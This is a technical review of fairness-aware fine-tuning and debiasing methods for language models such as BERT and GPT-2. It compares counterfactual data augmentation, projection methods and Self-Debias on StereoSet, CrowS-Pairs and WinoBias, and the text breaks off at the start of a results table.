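# Fairness-aware fine-tuning of transformer language models: combined debiasing methods and the limits of neutrality

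## Bias scores, fairness gaps and the stages at which a language model can be changed

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in context. Nearly all current ones are transformers, neural networks that represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words around it. Developers train them on very large collections of human writing, and the models reproduce many of the associations in that writing, including links between social groups and particular jobs, traits or crimes. Debiasing methods aim to reduce differences in how a model treats social groups by changing its data, training, representations or outputs. Fairness-aware fine-tuning applies such changes while developers train an existing model further. The characteristic that separates the groups, such as gender, race, religion or age, is called the protected attribute.

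In this literature, a model described as "debiased" may still be biased. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for the product of any debiasing method, whether or not the method worked. Researchers have tested these methods both singly and in combined pipelines, where two or more act on the same model. The questions are which methods do better together than alone, whether any method or pipeline has brought a model to neutrality, and when in a model's development developers should intervene. Neutrality here means no difference between groups on a stated measure, not political even-handedness. The measure must always be named, because a model that is neutral on one can be far from it on another.

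### Pre-training, fine-tuning and inference

In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts words withheld from a large body of text. Developers adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in hidden words from the context on both sides. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts each word from the words before it.

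Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller data set for a particular purpose. To turn BERT into a classifier of job applications, for instance, developers add a small output layer and train on applications with known outcomes, usually updating every parameter. "Upstream" refers to the model before this step and "downstream" to the fine-tuned model on its task. Chat models go through another kind of fine-tuning, on example conversations and human preferences. Li, Du and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* that users of very large models mostly skip task-specific fine-tuning, which is expensive at that size, and describe the task in a prompt.

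Inference is the use of the finished model. Its parameters stay fixed, so the output depends on the input and on the rule for choosing words from the predicted probabilities.

Language models learn group associations mainly during pre-training, from the same patterns of word co-occurrence that teach them grammar and facts. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, trace the bias to internet text that covers some groups thinly or in stereotypes. If "doctor" appears near "he" more often than near "she", a model that predicts the text well will reflect the imbalance, because the loss does not distinguish social patterns from grammatical ones. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, found that gender bias rose in systems older than today's transformers as training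 on ordinary text reduced the loss.

Later stages can add to the bias. Annotators may label fine-tuning data according to their own prejudices, and Li and colleagues note that fine-tuning can amplify associations from pre-training. Gallegos and colleagues add that bias can also arise outside training, when test data leave out part of the population or when a model is deployed in a setting it wasn't designed for.

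### Where debiasing methods act

Some methods change the data. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training examples with the group words swapped. Balanced training reweights or down-samples examples so that each group is equally represented within each label. Developers can apply either method before pre-training or before fine-tuning.

Other methods change the loss. The simplest add a penalty when the model represents "he" and "she", or other paired words, too differently. Adversarial training adds a second network, trained to predict the protected attribute from the main model's representations. As the main model learns its task, the loss penalizes it whenever the second network succeeds. Unlearning is further training that lowers the probability of chosen outputs, in this case stereotyped ones.

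Projection removes the directions in a model's representations that predict the protected attribute. Finally, developers can leave the model unchanged and adjust its outputs by altering word probabilities during generation, rewriting finished text, or changing a classifier's decisions group by group.

Published taxonomies sort these methods by stage but do not quite agree. Gallegos and colleagues have four stages: pre-processing, in-training, intra-processing (changing the behaviour of a trained model without more training) and post-processing. The software package described in *FairLangProc* (2025) has three, treating intra-processing as much the same as post-processing. Taxonomies also differ on projection. Gallegos and colleagues classify it as pre-processing because the cleaned representations can serve as the starting point for fine-tuning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *fairlib*,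 a toolkit for fair classification, classify it as post-processing because one can also apply it to the fixed representations of a model that has finished training. Any claim about when a method acts therefore has to specify how the experimenters used it.

The same toolkit can apply balanced training, adversarial training and projection to one BERT classifier with a single command. Shen and colleagues report that every combination of their 14 methods will run without modification, though this does not mean that every combination helps.

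### Swapping words, and what swapping misses

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is the most common change to the data. For the training sentence "He is a doctor", CDA adds "She is a doctor", so that "doctor" occurs equally often with both pronouns. In Lu and colleagues' general definition, a data set D contains inputs x with correct answers y, and an intervention c swaps the group words. The augmented data set is D together with every pair (c(x), y). The answer y stays the same because a change of gender should not alter, for example, whether a film review is favourable.

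Two-sided CDA trains on both the original sentence and the swapped one, while one-sided CDA trains only on the swapped one. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) proposes counterfactual data substitution, which gives each document an even chance of being swapped and so avoids duplicating the whole corpus. With three or more groups, the swaps also need coordinating. Replacing both "Christians" and "Muslims" in a sentence with "Jews" would destroy its meaning, so Xie and Lukasiewicz permute the groups within each sentence.

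The first difficulty with swapping gendered words is grammar. "Her" corresponds to "him" in some sentences and "his" in others, and a plain word list does not distinguish the two. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports errors in 22 of 500 swapped sentences checked (4.4%), most of them involving a pronoun that no longer matched a name. That error rate is tolerable in English, but simple swapping breaks down in languages such as Spanish and Hebrew, where adjectives and verbs agree in gender with nouns. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) explains that changing one word in these languages makes the rest of the sentence ungrammatical.

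Lu and colleagues did not swap gendered words that referred to a named person, to avoid turning Queen Elizabeth into a king. Hall Maudslay and colleagues pointed out that a passage about a powerful executive called Tom then keeps its "he" in both the original and the copy, so the augmented corpus contains the stereotyped association twice. They therefore swapped first names as well, matching 2,500 male and 2,500 female names by how common and how gender-specific they are in US records.

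Some associations contain no word to swap. "Football" and "business" are not on any list of gendered words, but both may sit close to masculine words, and so close to each other. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that CDA without name swaps left this indirect bias in place, at least in the older, context-free word representations they studied. Race and religion are also harder to debias than gender. Xie and Lukasiewicz got weaker results for them and suspected that CDA was the cause. Gallegos and colleagues make a more basic objection, that swapping treats groups as interchangeable when their histories and the harms they face differ.

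A trained rewriting model can replace the word list. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) collected 98,583 human rewrites that change a person's race, age or gender, including to non-binary or unspecified gender, and trained a model to produce more. The model's rewrites were better than those of rule-based systems, but they too can falsify facts, for example by turning a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor.

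### Bias in the model and bias in its decisions

Intrinsic bias is bias in a model's representations or word probabilities before it is applied to a particular task. Extrinsic bias is bias in the model's decisions or text on a task. Li and colleagues define both by comparing two inputs that differ in the group they represent. They count the model as biased if the values of an evaluation metric E for the two inputs differ by more than a threshold, which is ideally zero. They apply E to the pre-trained model's representations to measure intrinsic bias and to the fine-tuned model's predictions to measure extrinsic bias.

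Gallegos and colleagues observe that most metrics can measure either intrinsic or extrinsic bias, so the distinction describes models better than metrics, but it still matters for debiasing. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, argued for intrinsic tests because a biased downstream decision could come from the task's own training data as easily as from the pre-trained model. However, an intrinsic score may be a poor guide to bias in decisions, since Gallegos and colleagues describe the relationship between bias in representations and bias in applications as very weak.

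### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

Two intrinsic benchmarks recur throughout this research. StereoSet, by Nadeem and colleagues, contains 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion. Each offers three ways to continue or complete a text. For the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). Three numbers come out of it:

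- The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage of items in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype than to the anti-stereotype. A score of 50 is neutral.
- The language-modelling score (lms) is the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful option gets a higher probability than the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.
- The combined index is icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50. It runs from 0 for a model that always favours one side to 100 for an ideal model.

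The index includes a language-modelling score because a model that picks at random has a neutral stereotype score of 50. Its language-modelling score, also 50, distinguishes it from a capable model that is unbiased. But combining the two scores can hide differences in bias. On the gender items, Xie and Lukasiewicz report a stereotype score of 60.28 and a language-modelling score of 84.17 for BERT, against 62.65 and 91.01 for GPT-2. The resulting index values are about 66.9 for BERT and 68.0 for GPT-2, so GPT-2 ranks higher although its stereotype score is further from neutral. Another version of the index, in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), runs from 0 to 1 with lower values better. It counts choices among all three options at once, which changes the result for a random model.

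CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark introduced by Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), consists of 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine kinds of bias. One sentence in each pair is more stereotyping, and ideally only the words for the group differ, as in "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". Each sentence's score is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the words shared by both sentences, with each word hidden in turn. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyping sentence scores higher, and 50 is neutral. BERT scored 60.5, and two later models of the same general type, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1 and 67.0.

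StereoSet instead conditions on the words that the sentences share and compares the probabilities of the words that differ. Nangia and colleagues avoided this because a name like "John" may get a higher probability than "Shaniqua" just because it is more frequent in the training text. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) nevertheless scores CrowS-Pairs in the StereoSet manner, out of concern about the reliability of the original totals, so published CrowS-Pairs scores do not all measure quite the same thing.

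Small deviations from 50 deserve little weight. CrowS-Pairs has 262 gender pairs, and if the pairs are independent, a model that chose by coin flip would score between about 44 and 56 in 95% of runs. The range is wider for the 105 religion pairs. A score of exactly 50 can also hide strong preferences in opposite directions that cancel out, so Nangia and colleagues also examined the size of the preferences.

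The items themselves have serious faults. A 2021 audit of four such benchmarks, including these two, was led by Su Lin Blodgett and found that nearly half of the items were unclear about what stereotype they captured. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) reports that only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items passed the audit. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that CrowS-Pairs centres on US stereotypes and that its short, isolated sentences miss bias that depends on context.

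StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also disagree with each other. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) ran the gender items from both benchmarks on BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and several debiased versions. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks' scores was 0.325, too weak to distinguish from chance. It rose to 0.667 after they repaired faulty items and balanced the kinds of stereotype, because StereoSet focuses on personality traits and CrowS-Pairs on behaviour. A model that scores 50 on one benchmark may therefore score well above or below 50 on the other.

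### Fairness gaps in decisions

For extrinsic bias in classifiers, researchers mostly use group fairness measures, which compare a statistic such as the selection rate or error rate across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out the three that matter most here.

Demographic parity requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate. Equalized odds requires that groups have equal true positive rates (the share of people meriting a positive decision who get one) and equal false positive rates (the share of people not meriting one who get it anyway). Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rates between groups, so a gap of zero means that equal opportunity is met.

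Suppose a model screens 100 applicants from each of two groups for a job:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 12 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 8 |
| Selected in total | 50 | 20 |

The model selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a demographic parity gap of 30 percentage points. Group B's selection rate is 40% of group A's, below the 80% in the US hiring guideline that *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) cites as a looser criterion related to demographic parity. The true positive rates are 40/50 (80%) for group A and 12/20 (60%) for group B, which gives an equal-opportunity gap of 20 points. The false positive rates are 10/50 (20%) and 8/80 (10%). Because both the true and false positive rates differ between the groups, the model also fails equalized odds.

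These numbers illustrate two objections that Hardt and colleagues raised to demographic parity. A perfect model would select the 50 qualified applicants in group A and the 20 in group B. Its equal-opportunity gap would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would be 30 points, the same as the flawed model's. An employer could also reach parity by selecting 30 more unqualified people from group B, which would leave the qualified members of that group no better off.

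Equal opportunity also has weaknesses. A model that rejects every applicant has no gap on any of these measures, just as a random language model has a perfect stereotype score, so a fairness figure means little without an accuracy figure. A model can also treat men and women equally, or racial groups equally, on these measures and still have a large gap for a combination of the two, such as Black women. Many tasks have more than two possible answers, which leaves researchers with several gaps to merge into one number. For example, a widely used data set of online biographies has 28 occupations, each with its own gap between the true positive rates for men and women. Shen and colleagues found that papers vary widely in how they compute such gaps, which makes their results hard to compare.

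## Five debiasing methods tested one at a time on BERT and GPT-2

Judging a combined pipeline requires knowing how well each part works alone. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, by Nicholas Meade, Elinor Poole-Dayan and Siva Reddy, was to its authors' knowledge the first large comparison of this kind. They applied five methods, one at a time, to BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, separately for gender, race and religion: CDA, dropout, SentenceDebias, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and Self-Debias. The models are small and old by current standards, but later researchers still use the survey's code and scores as a baseline.

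### How the methods work

For CDA, Meade and colleagues trained each model for 2,000 more steps on a tenth of English Wikipedia, keeping the original sentences alongside the copies with swapped words. For dropout, they trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text without the swaps.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, normally to stop a model from memorizing its training examples. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, suggested that more dropout might also weaken the links between gendered words and other words, because it interrupts attention, the mechanism through which a transformer relates the words of a sentence to one another. They raised BERT's dropout rate, pre-trained the model for another 100,000 steps and measured weaker gender associations. The survey's much shorter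 training may explain part of its poorer results for dropout.

SentenceDebias is a projection method. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, describe four steps:

1. List matching words for each group, such as "man" and "woman", or "Judaism", "Christianity" and "Islam".
2. Find ordinary sentences that contain one of these words, and copy each sentence with the matching word for every other group.
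3. Run the sentences through the model and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the differences between matching sentences. The first k directions, v₁ to v_k, form the "bias subspace".
4. For any new sentence representation h, calculate the part that lies in the subspace and subtract it:

h_V = ⟨h, v₁⟩v₁ + … + ⟨h, v_k⟩v_k

ĥ = h − h_V

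Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the inner product, which measures how far h extends in the direction v. If h is (3, 4) and the only bias direction is (1, 0), then h_V is (3, 0) and the debiased representation ĥ is (0, 4).

INLP also removes directions, but it learns them from classifiers instead of deriving them from word pairs. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, start by training a linear classifier, with weights W, to predict the protected attribute from a representation x. The nullspace of W is the set of all x for which Wx = 0, where the classifier has nothing to go on. Projecting x onto the nullspace therefore makes that classifier useless. With two groups, W is a single vector w, and the projected representation is

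x − (⟨w, x⟩ / ⟨w, w⟩) w

A new classifier can usually still predict the attribute from another direction, so INLP trains one on the projected data, projects again, and repeats until no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than chance. The final transformation is the product of all the projections, P = P_m … P₁P₀. Each round removes at least one dimension from the representation. Meade and colleagues used 80 classifiers for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, where larger numbers proved unstable.

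The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on context-free word representations, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still got 85.0% right. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) showed that one well-chosen projection blocks linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds and disturbs the remaining information less, although INLP did better on a word-association test of bias. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) reports a similar limit for directions found with principal component analysis. Removing the first direction eliminated most of the bias along the gender direction, but associations between words remained, spread over many other dimensions.

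Self-Debias, as described by Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, works at inference and does not change the model's parameters or representations. The model predicts the next word twice, once from the text alone and once with an added sentence that encourages bias. For gender, Meade and colleagues used "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:". If the added sentence makes a word more probable, the method scales down that word's probability in the real output. Because the model itself is unchanged, the benefit does not carry over to a classifier fine-tuned from it. Schick and colleagues wrote that the method reduces bias without eliminating it, and hoped that others would combine it with complementary methods.

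### Scores for gender, race and religion

The first three columns of figures below are StereoSet stereotype scores, for which 50 is neutral. The last two show how gender debiasing affects language modelling. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. It is defined differently for BERT and GPT-2, so the two models' values are not comparable.

| Model and method | Gender | Race | Religion | Language-modelling score | Perplexity |
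|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 | 57.03 | 59.70 | 84.17 | 4.47 |
| + CDA | 59.61 | 56.73 | 58.37 | 83.08 | 4.10 |
| + dropout | 60.66 | 57.07 | 59.13 | 83.04 | 4.20 |
| + INLP | 57.25 | 57.29 | 60.31 | 80.63 | 6.15 |
| + SentenceDebias | 59.37 | 57.78 | 58.73 | 84.20 | 4.48 |
| + Self-Debias | 59.34 | 54.30 | 57.26 | 84.09 | 5.49 |
| GPT-2 | 62.65 | 58.90 | 63.26 | 91.01 | 30.16 |
| + CDA | 64.02 | 57.31 | 63.55 | 90.36 | 35.34 |
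| + dropout | 63.35 | 57.50 | 64.17 | 90.40 | 37.37 |
| + INLP | 60.17 | 58.96 | 63.95 | 91.62 | 42.53 |
| + SentenceDebias | 56.05 | 56.43 | 59.62 | 87.43 | 65.49 |
| + Self-Debias | 60.84 | 57.33 | 60.45 | 89.07 | 31.91 |

All 30 debiased scores are above 50, and 11 of them are further from 50 than the original model's score. The scores closest to 50 are 54.30 for race (BERT with Self-Debias), 56.05 for gender and 57.26 for religion. Chance does not explain these gaps. The part of StereoSet used here has 1,026 gender items, 3,996 race items and 623 religion items, so a model choosing at random would usually score within about 3 points of 50 on gender, 1.6 on race and 4 on religion.

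Meade and colleagues concluded that the methods work less consistently for race and religion than for gender. The difference is slight on StereoSet, where the stereotype score across all four models fell in 16 of 20 cases for gender and in 14 of 20 each for race and religion. The difference is larger for INLP, which lowered the gender score of every model but raised the race and religion scores of both BERT and GPT-2.

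Results on CrowS-Pairs were more erratic. INLP lowered BERT's gender score from 57.25 to 51.15, and SentenceDebias and Self-Debias both lowered it to 52.29, all scores that random choice could easily produce. The same three versions of BERT scored between 57 and 60 on StereoSet, so they were neutral on at most one of the two measures. INLP also raised BERT's race score on CrowS-Pairs from 62.33 to 67.96. SentenceDebias moved GPT-2's religion score from 62.86 to 35.24, which is further from 50 than before, in the opposite direction. The survey warns against drawing strong conclusions from such changes because the benchmark has so few religion pairs.

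The third benchmark, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), measures bias in representations directly. It places words in bland sentences such as "this is a [word]" and tests whether, for example, sentences about women lie closer to sentences about family than to sentences about careers. An effect size of zero means no difference. INLP cut BERT's average effect size for gender from 0.620 to 0.204, and SentenceDebias cut it to 0.434, as one might expect, since both methods delete gender information from representations. CDA and dropout increased the effect size for gender. For race, INLP made BERT slightly worse, with an average effect size of 0.639.

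Self-Debias was the most reliable of the five. It moved the score towards 50 in 22 of its 24 tests on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and the two exceptions were both tests of gender bias in ALBERT. Meade and colleagues called it the strongest method and said it had little effect on language modelling.

CDA and dropout often gave nearly identical results. On CrowS-Pairs, CDA lowered GPT-2's religion score from 62.86 to 51.43, and dropout lowered it to 52.38. On SEAT, they lowered its religion effect size from 0.376 to 0.138 and 0.134 respectively. Only CDA swaps religious words, but both methods include an extra round of training on Wikipedia, which may have caused much of the change. The survey includes no model trained further on the same text without swaps or added dropout, so the effect of the extra training can't be separated from that of the methods themselves.

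### Why a worse language model can look less biased

Because random choice gives a neutral stereotype score, damage to a model can pass for debiasing. Suppose that a damaged model guesses on a share q of the items and answers the rest as before. Its stereotype score (ss) and language-modelling score (lms) both drift towards 50:

new ss = (1 − q) × ss + q × 50

new lms = (1 − q) × lms + q × 50

In ALBERT, CDA for gender lowered the language-modelling score from 89.77 to 78.30, averaged over three training runs, which is the drop expected if the model guessed on about 29% of items. Guessing at that rate would also lower the stereotype score from 59.93 to about 57.1, close to the measured 56.86. The loss of language-modelling ability could therefore account for the whole improvement. For race, the same calculation predicts a stereotype score of about 55.2 after either CDA or dropout. The measured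 scores were 53.48 and 51.63 respectively, so some of that reduction needs another explanation. Real models do not degrade this simply, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how large an improvement must be to count as evidence of debiasing.

GPT-2 has a similar problem. SentenceDebias gave it the best gender score in the table, 56.05, but more than doubled its perplexity. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. A BERT model debiased with INLP had a nearly neutral stereotype score of 49.16, but its language-modelling score was 50.25, about what random choice would produce.

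Fine-tuning on a task mostly removed the damage that debiasing had done to word prediction. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the gender-debiased models on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. BERT's average score was 77.74 without debiasing and between 76.28 and 77.81 with it. Their explanation is that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever the task requires. ALBERT with dropout was an exception, falling from 79.10 to 73.44, mainly because it lost most of its ability to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

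### CDA through adapters, prefixes and prompts

Xie and Lukasiewicz tested whether CDA does less harm when the original parameters stay frozen. They trained only small additions to BERT and GPT-2 on swapped Wikipedia text. Adapter tuning inserts a small network into each layer, which compresses the representation H to fewer dimensions, expands it again and adds the result back:

H ← H + f(H W_down) W_up

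W_down and W_up are the trained weights and f is a nonlinear function. Prefix tuning adds a few trainable vectors to every layer, and the layer's attention mechanism treats them like extra words. Prompt tuning adds such vectors only at the input. For gender debiasing, the adapters and prefixes each had about 300,000 trainable parameters, less than 0.3% of BERT's total, and the prompts had 12,288.

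Adapters worked best for gender bias. They lowered BERT's bias score from 60.28 to 56.04 on StereoSet and from 57.25 to 51.68 on CrowS-Pairs, and its language-modelling score rose slightly. GPT-2's bias score fell from 62.65 to 60.33 on StereoSet and from 56.87 to 52.29 on CrowS-Pairs. Updating all of GPT-2's parameters on the same kind of data reduced bias less and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 81.8, whereas adapters raised it to 35.3.

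Xie and Lukasiewicz also got a better result with CDA, which scored poorly in the survey. When they updated all of BERT's parameters, they reached a StereoSet gender score of 56.43, against 59.61 in the survey. A likely reason for the gap is that they trained for longer, making two full passes over a fifth of the swapped Wikipedia text.

For race and religion the additions did much worse, even after Xie and Lukasiewicz made them considerably larger. Adapters raised BERT's race score on StereoSet from 57.03 to 59.10. On the religion pairs in CrowS-Pairs, BERT's score rose from 62.86 to 68.00 with adapters, 72.76 with prefixes and 83.05 with prompts. In three of the eight combinations of model, attribute and benchmark for race and religion, all three involving BERT, none of the additions reduced the bias score by a statistically significant amount. Self-Debias balanced bias and language modelling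 better in these cases. On religion, its combined StereoSet index for BERT was 72.00, compared with 69.37 for adapters.

Xie and Lukasiewicz blame the word lists, which are shorter for race and religion and contain more ambiguous words. The lists that Meade and colleagues published have more than 50 pairs for gender, but only six sets of three for race and six for religion. The race list includes "black" and "white", which often refer to colours, and "Africa, America, China", which are not races. Self-Debias needs no such list, because the sentence it adds to describe the bias draws on what the model has already learned.

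### What later tests confirmed and changed

Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, tried CDA, dropout and SentenceDebias on XLM-RoBERTa, a relative of RoBERTa trained on 100 languages. They debiased it with English text only, then measured bias in five languages on 1,042 CrowS-Pairs items, using machine translation for the four languages other than English. Their score is the average gap between the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair, scaled so that models can be compared. Zero is neutral, and the score ignores which of the two sentences the model prefers. All three methods reduced it in every language:

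| Language | CDA | Dropout | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7% | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| Chinese | 5.3% | 2.7% | 38.0% |
| Russian | 6.3% | 5.0% | 23.9% |
| Thai | 3.9% | 4.6% | 34.3% |
| Indonesian | 5.1% | 5.1% | 22.9% |

Debiasing again removed only part of the bias. XLM-RoBERTa's average score in English was 37.06, and a reduction of 22.4% leaves it at about 29. The ranking of methods changed, with SentenceDebias coming first in every language after modest results on BERT. Zhou and Lu suggest that languages share a bias subspace, so that directions found in English also work in other languages.

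Zhou and Lu report their reductions by language, not by attribute, so it is unclear whether race and religion were again harder to debias than gender. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025), which applied SentenceDebias and INLP to an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, likewise averages its scores over three types of bias. Zhou and Lu also give no language-modelling scores after debiasing, although their results show that these are needed. Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model with no official support for Thai, scored 12.96 in Thai and 26.40 in Chinese. They attribute the low Thai score to unintelligible or generic output.

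Tests on larger models have not supported the survey's favourable assessment of Self-Debias. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reran the older methods on models including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which had initial StereoSet scores of 72.25 for gender, 65.01 for race and 60.87 for religion. Of the older methods, Self-Debias lowered these scores the most, to 65.46, 60.88 and 58.57. But for gender it also lowered the language-modelling score by 40 points. The resulting model chose meaningful words over meaningless ones only slightly more often than chance, and it still preferred stereotypes. SentenceDebias and INLP removed little bias, though they also did little damage to language modelling. A newer method of the same name, presented in *Self-Debias* (2026), instead trains a model to correct its own biased answers.

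Later work attributed part of the drop in language modelling under CDA to the quality of the swapped text. Parihar and colleagues found that ordinary CDA for gender, applied to news commentary, lowered BERT's language-modelling score from 79.87 to 68.41. They then had a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more natural context, and discarded the 30% for which the smaller model's uncertainty about meaning was highest. With this data, BERT scored 78.67 on language modelling, and its stereotype score was 57.75, compared with 58.55 under ordinary CDA and 59.95 with no debiasing. GPT-2's stereotype score fell from 63.17 to 56.13, and its language-modelling score fell by about two points instead of eight. When they fine-tuned the models on tasks such as classifying biographies by occupation, the richer text reduced bias in the models' decisions only about as much as ordinary CDA did,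 apart from a gain for BERT on a test of sentence similarity.

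## Gender-swapped data combined with changes to embeddings or the loss

CDA alone reduced bias in BERT and GPT-2 only modestly, and it sometimes made them worse at language modelling. Researchers had begun to combine it with other methods before either model existed. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) combined gender-swapped training data with debiased word embeddings. Embeddings at that time represented each word with one fixed list of numbers, regardless of context.

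### Swapped data and debiased embeddings

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The doctor hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed", "he" is the doctor. Zhao and colleagues built a test called WinoBias from 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations, which they classed as mostly male or mostly female using US labour statistics. The pronoun's gender never helps to find the right answer, which fits the stereotype in pro-stereotyped sentences and goes against it in anti-stereotyped ones. A system's gap is the difference between its F1 scores (a measure of accuracy out of 100) on the pro-stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Type 1 sentences, like the one about the doctor, require knowledge of the world, while in type 2 sentences the grammar also points to the answer.

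Such systems were trained on OntoNotes, a corpus in which more than 80% of the people referred to with gendered pronouns are male. Zhao and colleagues replaced names with codes and swapped gendered words, so that "John went to his house" would become "E1 went to her house", and trained on the original and swapped text together. They also debiased the resources that the systems relied on. For a neural system, they used embeddings with the gender direction projected out. For an older system built on hand-designed features, they balanced a list of how often each noun refers to men and to women. The table gives the gaps on the development half of WinoBias, with daggers marking those that were not statistically significant.

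| Version | Neural, type 1 | Neural, type 2 | Feature-based, type 1 | Feature-based, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6 | 13.5 | 10.6 | 15.7 |
| Names hidden | 21.3 | 16.1 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| Names hidden, resources debiased | 7.9 | 0.9† | 0.2† | 3.6† |
| Names hidden, swapped data added | 5.9 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| All three | 1.1† | 2.1† | 1.9 | 2.5† |

The combination clearly outperformed its individual methods in only one column, for the neural system on type 1 sentences. In the other three, debiased resources without swapped data had already made the gap statistically insignificant.

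On the test half of WinoBias, the full combination cut the neural system's gaps from 27.2 and 11.3 points to 2.1 and 0.4, and the feature-based system's from 4.6 and 10.7 points to 1.7 and 0.6. None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant, and F1 on OntoNotes fell by less than a point. Zhao and colleagues concluded that they had eliminated the bias that WinoBias measures, but noted that passing the test does not show that a system is free of bias. WinoBias tests neutrality between men and women in English sentences built on two patterns, with about 400 sentences in each condition. Some of the parity came from lower scores on stereotyped sentences. On type 2 test sentences, the neural system's pro-stereotyped score fell from 88.6 to 78.4, while its anti-stereotyped score rose only from 77.3 to 78.0.

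Both systems predate transformers. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) tested a coreference system that used ELMo, a recurrent network whose word representations depend on context, as those of transformers do. Training on gender-swapped data again made the WinoBias gap insignificant, while neutralizing the embeddings was less effective.

A system can pass WinoBias and still rely on gender stereotypes when a sentence contains no gendered word. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) tests for this with sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". A biased system resolves "they" more accurately when an adjective stereotypically applied to women describes someone in a mostly female occupation. Dawkins tested a system that used both ELMo and fixed embeddings, and debiased only the fixed ones.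 Combining projected embeddings with gender-swapped data reduced the WinoBias gap from 29.0 to 2.1 percentage points, close to the result of Zhao and colleagues, but increased the gap on the new sentences from 17.4 to 27.0 points.

Pairing swapped data with GN-GloVe embeddings had the opposite result. These embeddings are trained from the start to confine gender to a single component, which users then discard. Adding swapped data cut the gap on the new sentences from 18.3 to 2.4 points but widened the gap on WinoBias from 2.3 to 7.0. On WinoBias, the system became more accurate on anti-stereotyped sentences than on stereotyped ones. None of the ten versions that Dawkins tested had a gap below 5 points on both tests.

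### A loss term that equalizes paired words

A year after WinoBias, Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, combined CDA with a change to the loss. Their model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time, and they trained it on about 8 million words from the Daily Mail. At each position t, the added term compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two words of each gender pair:

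L_B(t) = (1/G) Σᵢ |log(p(fᵢ) / p(mᵢ))|

Here fᵢ and mᵢ are the female and male words of pair i, and G is the number of pairs. If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.04 and "she" 0.01, that pair contributes |log(0.25)|, or about 1.39. A pair with equal probabilities contributes nothing. The full loss adds this term, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual prediction loss. The term makes "actor" and "actress" equally likely without affecting how likely either is compared with "congressman".

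The table shows two of the bias measures. Co-occurrence bias measures how unevenly neutral words appear near male and female words in generated text. Occupation bias compares the probabilities of words such as "man" and "woman" after a phrase such as "The doctor is a". Zero is neutral on both, and a male-to-female ratio of 1 means the generated text contains as many male words as female ones.

| Training | Co-occurrence bias | Occupation bias | Male-to-female ratio | Perplexity |
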